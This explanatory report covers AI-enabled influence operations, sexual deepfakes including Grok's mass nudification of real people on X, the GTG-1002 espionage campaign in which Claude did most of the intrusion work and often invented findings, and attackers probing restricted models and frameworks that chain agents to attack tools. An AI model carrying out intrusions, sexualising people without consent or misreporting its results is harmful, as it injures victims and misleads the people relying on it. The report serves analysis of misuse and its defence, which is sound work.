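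On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. Its report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, calls them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". Both combined ChatGPT with older methods of getting a story into the news.

The Russian operators ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, under an invented director called Mia Clark, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they hired local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Those employees did genuine research, which made up much of what the centre published, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked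 documents, but seem to have used it mostly to write progress reports for their superiors, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (NPR, 2026).

They also spread fake audio. In a clip that circulated during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water, which the government denied. A deepfake detector might have caught the clip, but it would not have flagged the honest reports by employees of the Social Research Center, on which the center's respectability depended.

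The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and offered their articles to real publications. Roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published almost 100 articles, many about the war between the United States and Iran. Judging by the few comments and reactions, readers often paid little attention.

OpenAI rates the impact of such operations from 1 to 6 and seldom goes above 2. It gave the Russian operation a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. An earlier operation, which spread false claims that ChatGPT user data had been compromised, got the lowest rating. OpenAI found it active only on X and saw no sign that the claims had spread further. The news brand "Newstop Africa", which had an AI newsreader, had only 172 followers on X, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared its videos more widely. When OpenAI compared the campaigns mentioned by the accounts it banned in October,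 it found that placing stories in established media apparently reached more people than using fake social media accounts.

These ratings measure how far a story travels. An official denial shows that a government took a rumour seriously, not that the public believed it, and a denial can spread the rumour further. Some of the claims of success come from the operators' own reports to their bosses, and the operators presumably wanted to report good news. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own products, so it cannot say how many front organisations operate without ChatGPT. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had exposed another Russian effort to promote a self-described community of experts.

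### Persuasion depends on delivery

Language models are good at arguing about politics when people engage with them. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But the participants had agreed to read what the researchers showed them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most studies of AI persuasion rely on such enforced exposure.

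Persuading a voter takes two steps, which Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, call "receive" and "accept". The voter has to encounter the message and then be moved by it. As a rough approximation:

average change in opinion = share of people reached × change among those reached

How an argument is delivered can affect both factors, possibly in opposite directions. Suppose, for illustration, that an open argument with a chatbot moved participants' opinions by 20 points, while a chatbot that covertly slipped the same arguments into other conversations moved its users' opinions by 1 point.

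The covert method would then have to reach 20 times as many people to have the same total effect. That could happen, because few voters would choose to argue with a campaign's chatbot, while anyone who secretly controlled a popular assistant could reach its existing users. An evaluator who measured only the open conversation, and assumed that a hidden campaign would work as well on each person, could badly misjudge the hidden campaign's effect.

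### Whether distribution is still the bottleneck

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that distribution is the main bottleneck for influence operations, because AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to spread. The events of 2026 mostly support this. American campaigns paid far more to show their AI ads than it would have cost to make them without AI. The Russian operators built an institution and put people on its payroll, and they had much more success than the AI newsreader did.

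But AI has begun to help with distribution too. Editors took the Iranian operation's articles as genuine and published them to their own readers. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that one Republican operative expects AI agents to phone voters and try to persuade them. Chatbots are also becoming a distribution channel themselves. In an industry survey that Xinhua cites, about two in five voters had received election information through an AI search summary, and consultants now advise candidates on how to influence the models' answers about them.

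Daepp and colleagues think that social context and the fear of legal or reputational damage limited Indian creators' use of deepfakes in 2024 more than quality, cost or distribution did. If they are right, these limits are weaker for a foreign operator who cannot be sued and has no local reputation to lose, and AI translation helps that operator most.

Distribution is probably still the main obstacle for anyone without an audience, which includes most covert operations. A party that can buy airtime, or a company with a popular chatbot, probably finds it harder to change people's minds than to reach them. Kapoor and Narayanan expect false claims to win over very few people who disagree with the message, with or without AI. The evidence would be much better if platforms published how many people saw each known fake. CIVICUS found that only Meta released even limited figures after the 2024 elections,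 and those did not include reach.

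## Sexual deepfakes and the services that supply them

The election counts leave out sexual deepfakes, even though the word "deepfake" comes from Reddit, where users were putting celebrities' faces into pornography. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) cites academic research showing that by 2023 a single forum, Mr. Deepfakes, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people. The longest list of election incidents for 2024 has 215 entries. Neither the difference between a video and an incident nor the ease of counting material kept on one forum explains so large a gap.

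Public worry still went mainly to politics, in the forecasts for 2024 as in Facebook's 2020 rule on AI video.

A sexual deepfake can hurt the person in it even if only a few classmates or colleagues see it and all of them know it is fake, whereas a political fake works only if it reaches voters and convinces some of them. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) summarises interviews in which victims of image-based sexual abuse, which includes real pictures as well as fakes, described isolation and broken relationships.

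### Counting the victims

The popular statistic that up to 95% of online deepfakes are non-consensual pornography is close to useless. Kitson (2026) repeats it in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, along with the claim that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women, but gives no method or date for either figure. A percentage of all deepfakes also doesn't measure the number of victims, which could rise while the percentage falls if harmless AI video becomes more common.

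For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or candid images of women. They found the names of 50 members. Forty-six were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

That figure covers a broad category, everyone "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, about one in 35 of the female members. Another 22 appeared on pages that placed a link to an AI tool beside their portrait or biography. Many of the other results were traces in search engines, some from pages that may never have held an image. But a search by name misses any image that nobody labelled, and the risk to politicians is a poor guide to the risk to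 schoolgirls.

Surveys of the general public could fill that gap, but their results vary widely even for older kinds of abuse. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) lists only three earlier studies of how many people had been photographed or filmed intimately without consent, with rates from 10.7% to 33.2%. Deepfakes are even harder to survey because many victims presumably never learn that the images exist.

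### What a nudification service needs

*Nudification* means using AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude or sexual image. Making sexual deepfakes used to take considerable skill. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) describes how newer image generators removed that barrier and how businesses then packaged the generators for customers. The paper calls Gibson and colleagues' study of 20 paid nudification websites the first systematic audit of these businesses. According to Fontana and colleagues' summary, many of the sites targeted women, and some offered to put the person in a sexual position as well as undress her.

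Such a site is a composite pipeline, and most of its parts are ordinary. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps what the trade as a whole relies on:

- training data, image models, and a website or app that makes the models easy to use
- developer platforms and other critical service providers, such as hosting companies
- search engines, advertising platforms, app stores and online communities, through which customers find the tools
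- channels for passing on the finished images
- payment processors

A site with paying customers also needs a way for them to sign in, and large technology companies offer log-in buttons that any website can add. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, app stores are often the main way people get nudification apps.

The ordinary services behind sexual deepfakes matter because their suppliers can withdraw them. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, closed in 2025. According to its closing notice, a critical service provider had permanently ended its service and data had been lost. The provider's decision therefore seems to have helped shut the forum, years after researchers and journalists had first drawn attention to it.

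The effect on the wider trade is less clear. The 4chan study still found plenty of nudified images to analyse in 2026, and a site that loses one host or payment company can look for another. Search results can also remain after a site closes. Shultz and colleagues found 26 members of the European Parliament in results for domains that no longer existed, and they want search engines to drop all results for a domain once the authorities have seized it.

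### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. It has a public account there, and anyone who can see a conversation can see the pictures that Grok posts in it. The main events took about two weeks:

- December 2025: xAI introduced image editing, which let users alter photographs of real people by typing a request.
- 31 December: Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made, and interest exploded.
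- 8 January 2026: X limited Grok's image creation on the network to users who paid for certain premium features.
- 12 January: Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X.
- 14 January: X restricted the feature further, and said that nobody could use Grok's account there to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

The number of images fell sharply after 8 January, according to Conger and colleagues. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

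Later reports suggest that the problem shrank but persisted. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit material still on the Grok platform. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok would sexualise pictures even when the user said the people pictured had not consented.

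### How researchers estimated the scale

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Two groups estimated how many were sexual. Conger and colleagues at the New York Times took a set of 525,000 images, used one AI model to pick out those of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. Their deliberately cautious estimate was that 41% of the images Grok posted, or 1.8 million, were sexual.

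The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million images overall, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center included men and children, and anyone in underwear or swimwear. Given these differences, the two estimates are reasonably consistent. Neither group could check consent, and both counted images rather than people, so the number of victims is unknown.

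The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of 23,000 over eleven days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports this as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the figure is a central estimate, not a minimum. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which is appalling even at the low end, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition.

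Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok still made sexualised images of real people after the restrictions. They collected 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and were able to analyse about 50,000 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human annotator confirmed that in 1,526 of them a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. These made up 3.05% of the conversations analysed, or 2.94% excluding cases where users said the picture was of themselves.

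The fall from at least 41% to 3% exaggerates the improvement, because Fontana and colleagues used a stricter definition that required an explicit request. They also left out 1,436 conversations whose pictures had disappeared, perhaps because moderators had removed the worst ones. But even if all of those conversations had been abusive, the share would have been below 6%. Their sample contains nothing from the private app.

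About four-fifths of the people in the confirmed cases looked feminine. Fontana and colleagues estimate that nearly a quarter were private individuals, but this is shaky because their model identified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time in a check. A fifth of the cases came from just nine accounts, so X could have prevented many cases by suspending a few users.

### The model, the price and the social network

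If Grok had refused to sexualise photographs of real people, none of this would have happened on X, whatever it cost to use. But the model's abilities alone do not explain the fourteenfold rise in images, which followed Musk's post. Nudification tools had existed for years, and the editing feature seems to have been available for at least part of the quieter period before 31 December.

Free access mattered too, since the number of images fell when X began to charge. This change was the closest thing to an experiment in the episode, but other factors may have contributed to the fall. Paying usually means giving a company payment details, which may have deterred people as much as the price did. Public anger was also growing that week, and X tightened the rules again six days later.

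The social network probably did most to make the abuse so large and so public. Fontana and colleagues write that people previously had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, make the image in private, and post it somewhere. On X, one public request replaced these steps. The photographs and the audience were already there, and each result showed other users what they could ask for. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the New York Times that earlier tools had never had such distribution or ease of use.

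Large-scale abuse can also happen in private, without a social network. In October 2026, ten leading nudification sites drew more than 38 million visits, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). Visits don't show how many images were made, and nobody has published a count for those sites or for Grok's own app. X's contribution to public humiliation is therefore clearer than its contribution to the total number of images.

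This case is some evidence against the claim that harm comes mostly from combinations of tools, because one company controlled nearly every step and an ordinary test of the image model would have revealed the danger. An evaluator who looked only at the model would have underestimated the scale of the harm but still recommended the right safeguard.

X's own assessors made a different mistake by assessing the social network without its built-in chatbot, Grok. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires X to assess the risks of its service, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One report called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

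### Laws on images

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act focuses on the image. Platforms must remove an intimate picture shared without consent, and any copies, within 48 hours of a request, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), which reprints official advice. The rule covers both deepfakes and real photographs, so nobody has to work out how a picture was made. If a platform misses the deadline, victims can report it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026. Shultz and colleagues report that Britain now has a 48-hour rule too.

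A removal deadline addresses a real failure to act on reports. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on X in which reports of non-consensual sexual images led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints about such images quickly succeeded. But removal comes after the harm, and the victim has to find the image first. Removal also does little to reduce demand. They cite a study of three forums where people made sexual deepfakes, which found that new US regulation had not reduced activity.

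### Laws on tools

The EU has gone further and banned the tools. The ban was not in the European Commission's original proposal of November 2025. Governments and the European Parliament added it in March 2026, after the Grok scandal, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It took effect on 2 December 2026 and applies to a provider in either of two situations, which Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out:

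- The system's intended purpose is to make sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- The system was built for something else, but such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

People who use a system to make such images also break the law, whatever the system was for. The ban can cover a general chatbot as well as the one famous kind of app.

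Even so, the ban would not cover many of the pictures that prompted it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limits its rule on images of adults to realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and excludes partly nude images that show neither. It would often not protect a woman whom Grok put in a bikini. The drafters chose a narrow definition because they also wanted to allow clothes-fitting apps and medical uses.

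Enforcement has hardly begun. NewsIreland.EU reports that nine of the ten leading sites were still online on the day the ban took effect, and that the other, under Estonian law, appeared to have gone. One day is too short to judge the ban, but many of these sites are small and offshore, which may make it hard to enforce. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and Jarovsky notes that small companies face the lower of the two, so a site with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000.

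Tool bans also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Minnesota passed one, and xAI sued to block it in July 2026. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who has no sympathy for Grok or nudification apps, thinks the law is so broad that it clearly violates the right to free speech.

### Laws on platforms and suppliers

In principle, platform laws fit the Grok episode best, because X supplied the audience, but enforcement has been slow. The European Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act in early 2026 and had not decided it by 3 December. Vergnolle argues that Europe should enforce this law vigorously before adding new ones.

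In Britain, Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, so it could pursue only X. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists no findings on those duties yet. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. X changed Grok within two weeks of the surge, long before any regulator had reached a decision, though the threat of one may have contributed.

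Regulators are also starting to look at the suppliers. On the first day of its ban, the European Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop serving a platform. Shultz and colleagues want permanent duties for app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars. Targeting suppliers looks more promising than pursuing each site, since an anonymous operator abroad can ignore a fine but cannot easily do without customers' payments. The closure of Mr. Deepfakes is encouraging, but it is a single case. A supplier that receives thousands of complaints may also cut off lawful adult sites along with the abusive ones.

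## The 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude Code

One company supplied nearly every part of the Grok episode, but in the best-known cyberattack using AI, the attackers combined the parts themselves. Most of those parts were security programs that anyone can download.

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run programs. Over the next ten days it traced the activity, banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, calls the attackers GTG-1002. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had "high confidence" that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

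The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports breaches at 30 or more organisations, but that was the number of targets.

### People, model and software

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual technical steps of breaking in and stealing data. In general terms, the group divided the labour like this:

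- People chose the targets. They also gave permission before the attack moved from looking to breaking in, before it used stolen passwords to go further, and before it took data away.
- Claude surveyed the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code, sorted stolen data by its intelligence value and kept records.
- Ordinary security programs did jobs such as scanning networks and cracking passwords.
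- Software that the group had built passed tasks and results between Claude and those programs, and kept track of each intrusion over several days.

People could spend very little time on an intrusion once it was running. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, while the person spent five to twenty minutes. At the busiest times, Claude carried out several operations a second, too fast for anyone to have typed the requests.

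But the 80 to 90% covers only the intrusions themselves. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the hardest part of the system was building the software framework, which people did. People also checked Claude's output at four or more points in the attack. Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude, so its estimate probably misses work people did elsewhere. For example, the group seems to have handed its access to other teams after some intrusions, and nobody has described what those teams did.

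Klein thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. That estimate is rough, but it may be a better measure of what the AI added than the percentage is, because it compares the campaign with one that had no AI.

### Ordinary tools, custom connections

The report's central finding is that the operation relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source tools for penetration testing, in which security professionals try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Most of the group's own programming connected these tools to Claude. Claude did write attack code for particular flaws, but Anthropic concludes that the ability to carry out cyberattacks increasingly comes from orchestrating common resources rather than from technical innovation.

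The campaign partly supports the claim that harm comes mostly from combinations. Claude worked at almost every stage, and a single system carrying out nearly the whole sequence counts against that claim. But without the framework, somebody would have had to move each result to the next tool by hand, as the fraudsters in the Arup case apparently did. If Klein's estimate is about right, the bottleneck was skilled labour, and relieving it took the model, the tools and the framework together.

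An evaluator who had asked Claude about any one of these steps would have learned little about the campaign. Scanning a network and cracking a password with a standard program are both routine. A useful test would have needed to give the model similar tools and scaffolding, then measure how far it got and how often a person had to step in.

### Invented findings

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The group had to check everything Claude reported, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

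Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that these inventions may explain why the group succeeded against so few of its targets. Good defences could also explain it, and Anthropic does not say why individual attempts failed. It is also hard to call a handful out of 30 targets a low success rate without knowing how often state hackers normally get into organisations of this kind.

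### Doubts about the evidence

Many security experts were unimpressed, complaining mainly that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's computers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Murray noted that good incident reports usually include them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. That may have helped the recipients, but it did not let anyone else check the report.

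The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic's central finding was nearly the same, but Beaumont takes it as a reason for calm. Beaumont has a point about defence, since an organisation that can already detect a common scanning program can detect it when an AI model runs it. But detection only helps if someone responds in time, and a group that can attack many targets at once, at several operations a second, leaves defenders less time to respond.

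Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. Her objection is the most important one because it concerns the marginal risk. Anthropic's report has no comparison with a similar campaign run without AI.

Others questioned how autonomous the campaign had been, or why Anthropic was publicising it. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, told Live Science that it looked like a "hybrid model", with AI orchestrating the work under human direction. That is close to Klein's own description. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how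 people see the dangers of AI, although its report on the campaign also drew attention to the misuse of its own product.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to notice them, and wondered whether they wanted to be seen. Perhaps they did, or perhaps they found Claude better than anything they could run privately.

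Nobody outside Anthropic can check the 80 to 90% figure, but a different case provides better outside evidence for the general pattern. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations, and the security company Gambit published its findings in April 2026. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the part of the campaign that affected a water utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, examined more than 350 artifacts from the intrusion and concluded that current AI models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial control systems, but can make such systems more visible to an intruder already inside an office network.

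The intruder had shown no expertise in industrial systems, yet identified a possible route to them within hours of getting into the utility's ordinary network. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* attributes this to existing techniques that AI helped the intruder apply quickly. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the intruder used both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, so each company's records probably showed only part of the operation. This problem did not arise in the same way with GTG-1002.

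### MITRE ATT&CK

Security analysts often compare attacks using ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American organisation MITRE maintains. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base of adversaries' tactics and techniques, based on real-world observations, that gives defenders a common language. A *tactic* is an attacker's goal at some point in an attack, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. A *technique* is a way of achieving that goal, such as phishing to get into a network.

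The main catalogue, which covers attacks on ordinary business systems, had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Older studies count 14 tactics because MITRE did not split one of them in two until April 2026.

Unlike the stages of the kill chain, these tactics have no fixed order. Attackers may skip some or return to others several times. In *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees tells students to treat the catalogue as a vocabulary.

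MITRE's entry for the GTG-1002 campaign lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. Nearly all are ordinary, such as scanning for weaknesses, using valid accounts and copying data from databases. One item records that the group obtained open-source tools, and another that it obtained access to an AI system. No item covers combining the two, which MITRE mentions only in the introduction and in a comment about the group's servers.

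### The 832 banned accounts

In June 2026 Anthropic used the catalogue to study many more attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, picked out the techniques in each summary and matched them to ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations.

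Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About two-thirds (560) used it to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up three parts:

risk score = threat the attacker poses + model's contribution + actual or possible impact

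Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Anthropic chose addition because it wanted partial evidence to count. If someone uses Claude to write working malware but there is no sign of a victim, multiplying by an impact of zero would give a score of zero, while adding still gives a fairly high one. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

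GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. It had used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. That was nearly twice the median of 16 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had used a similar number, and several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. Across the whole group, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so differences in the number of techniques account for roughly 7% of the variation in scores.

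Technical skill did little better. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28.

### Why a list of techniques misses orchestration

An ATT&CK list records which techniques someone used, but not who or what chose them, how quickly one led to the next, or how many intrusions ran side by side. Two groups that use the same 30 techniques would therefore have identical lists, even if one relies on a few skilled people who type every command and need several weeks for each target, while the other uses software that chooses each step from the result of the last and works on many targets at once.

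In the terms of Schneier's attack trees, the list gives the nodes that an attacker passed through, but not the connections between them or the costs. Software can make an entire branch much cheaper to follow without changing any of its nodes.

Guru and colleagues think GTG-1002 differed from the medium-risk accounts mainly in its scaffolding, which let Claude chain techniques together and make decisions along the way. They note that ATT&CK had no entries for this and want MITRE to add some. MITRE's October release did add AI-related techniques and an entry for the Mexican breach. The new techniques include two forms of prompt injection, in which an attacker gets an AI system to follow planted instructions. Those entries help describe attacks on AI systems, but they would not distinguish the two imaginary groups.

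An analyst can still learn something from which techniques an attacker uses, even if counting them helps little. In the study, the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, nearly 10 points above the overall average of 46.8, and no other technique was as strong a marker of high risk.

The correlation may also reflect how Anthropic chose the sample. It picked these 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because it knew enough about them to identify their techniques. That probably left out many accounts with only one or two visible techniques. Cutting off one end of a range tends to weaken a correlation, so breadth may matter more among attackers in general than it did here. The sample also excludes anyone Anthropic failed to catch and anyone who used only another company's models.

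A more serious problem is that Anthropic devised the score itself, and the score is partly circular. One of its three parts is the model's contribution, so a group that leaves most of the work to Claude will tend to score highly whatever damage it does. GTG-1002 had also broken into government systems, which presumably raised its score for impact. Guru and colleagues checked whether technical skill was driving the results and found that removing it barely changed the ranking. But they report no comparable measurement of orchestration across all 832 accounts, so the argument that orchestration is important rests mainly on GTG-1002. That argument is a plausible reading of one case, but the score of 100 adds little independent support for it.

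The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic takes this as a sign that attackers are using AI for riskier work, but acknowledges that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

### The same method in other hands

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It says that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. These are five of them:

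| Attackers | Scale | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking operators with apparent links to state espionage | More than 20 organisations targeted, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | Custom malware, which AI agents revised when security products detected it |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group | Data from about 200 client organisations taken through one software provider | AI agents did nearly all the work in that theft |
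| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | More than a dozen possible unknown flaws found in a month |
| A lone French-speaking hacktivist | 42 targets, with access to at least 14 | A month of work on stolen access keys for AI models |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | A failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model |

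The most important change since 2025 may be that attackers can now download frameworks that do much of what GTG-1002's custom software did. If building that software was the hardest part, as Klein said, that part is now much easier. Companies other than Anthropic have reported this too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes intrusions in which attackers used such frameworks. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns in which AI agents worked with standard tools, though the agents left distinctive traces. Both teams work for companies that sell security services, but they have their own data.

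CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* states the report's boldest conclusion in its title. Anthropic argues that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, and that these campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The best example is the hacktivist, who alone got into at least a third of 42 targets and built a search engine for the stolen personal data. But Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and says they are not typical. It also did not measure how the same people would have done without AI, so the report does not show what an average attacker can now do.

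The report is partly inconsistent about ordinary techniques. It says that many commentators focus on AI that develops exploits at scale, but that the greater danger is that attackers can work faster and more widely across the whole kill chain. In 2011, Hutchins and colleagues said much the same about the industry's fixation on zero-day exploits. According to Anthropic, none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. They used stolen passwords, phishing, attacks on unpatched devices and other methods that defenders know well.

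Yet several of the attackers found new flaws. The Chinese-speaking group found multiple previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab. The hacktivist used an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, to get into at least four sites. These flaws may belong to familiar types, which would make Anthropic's statement technically correct, but defenders still can't install a fix until one exists. The Russian-speaking operators also had a large set of custom tools, whereas GTG-1002 had mostly relied on public ones. When AI makes custom tools easy to build, the distinction between ordinary and custom tools becomes less useful for judging an attacker.

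The report also weakens the case for treating autonomy as the main sign of danger. In several of the most serious intrusions, a person directed every step. Anthropic now treats autonomy and harm separately. Autonomy lowers costs and increases the speed and number of attacks, but the severity of each attack depends on many other things. This view is more convincing than the June study's suggestion that orchestration separates low-risk from high-risk attackers. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

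### The absence of the most capable models

All the cyber misuse in the September report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found none on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. In June, Guru and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers, which makes it the kind of system people tend to focus their assessments on.

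Attackers stole the records of hundreds of organisations without using the most capable models. An assessor who had studied only Mythos would have missed every one of these operations, which is a fair criticism of such a narrow assessment. One could go further and conclude that the most capable models hardly matter.

Mythos might still have made a difference. Attackers generally take the easiest way to a goal, and Anthropic had made Mythos hard to misuse. The company says its safeguards greatly reduce the ability of Fable and Mythos to perform harmful cyber tasks. In early June 2026 it was also still studying its most capable model's offensive abilities before releasing it to the wider public, so most attackers could not have used that model for at least the first six months of the nine-month period. Under those conditions, one would expect little misuse even of a very dangerous model.

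There is also some direct evidence of demand for restricted models. Anthropic reports that groups have tried to reach them through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One misuse case outside cyberattacks involved illicit distillation of a Fable or Mythos-class model, which means training another model on its outputs without permission. Among the attackers, the clearest example is the Russian-speaking criminal in the table, who tried more than a dozen ways of reaching a pre-release Claude model and failed each time. This attacker had a working set of attack methods and evidently still thought a restricted model was worth the trouble. The motive is uncertain, though, because stolen access to AI has resale value and the attacker may have wanted to sell it.

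Anthropic can also report only the misuse it finds, and a more capable model might help its users avoid detection. Figures on how often people asked Fable and Mythos for help with attacks, and how often the safeguards stopped them, would be more informative than the absence of reported cases. Tests on simulated networks can show what a model can do without safeguards, but not whether criminals would choose to use it.

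On current evidence, safeguards and restricted access are probably a large part of the explanation. The September cases are a good reason to watch weaker models more closely, but they don't justify relaxing the restrictions on stronger ones.

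## Tests of whether one model can carry out a whole cyberattack

Testers measure what the most capable models could do by switching off their safeguards and giving them a simulated network to attack. The results from 2026 are the strongest evidence against the idea that combinations of tools matter more than the leading model. In the latest tests, a single model started with a connection to a company network and took control of its most protected part without human help.

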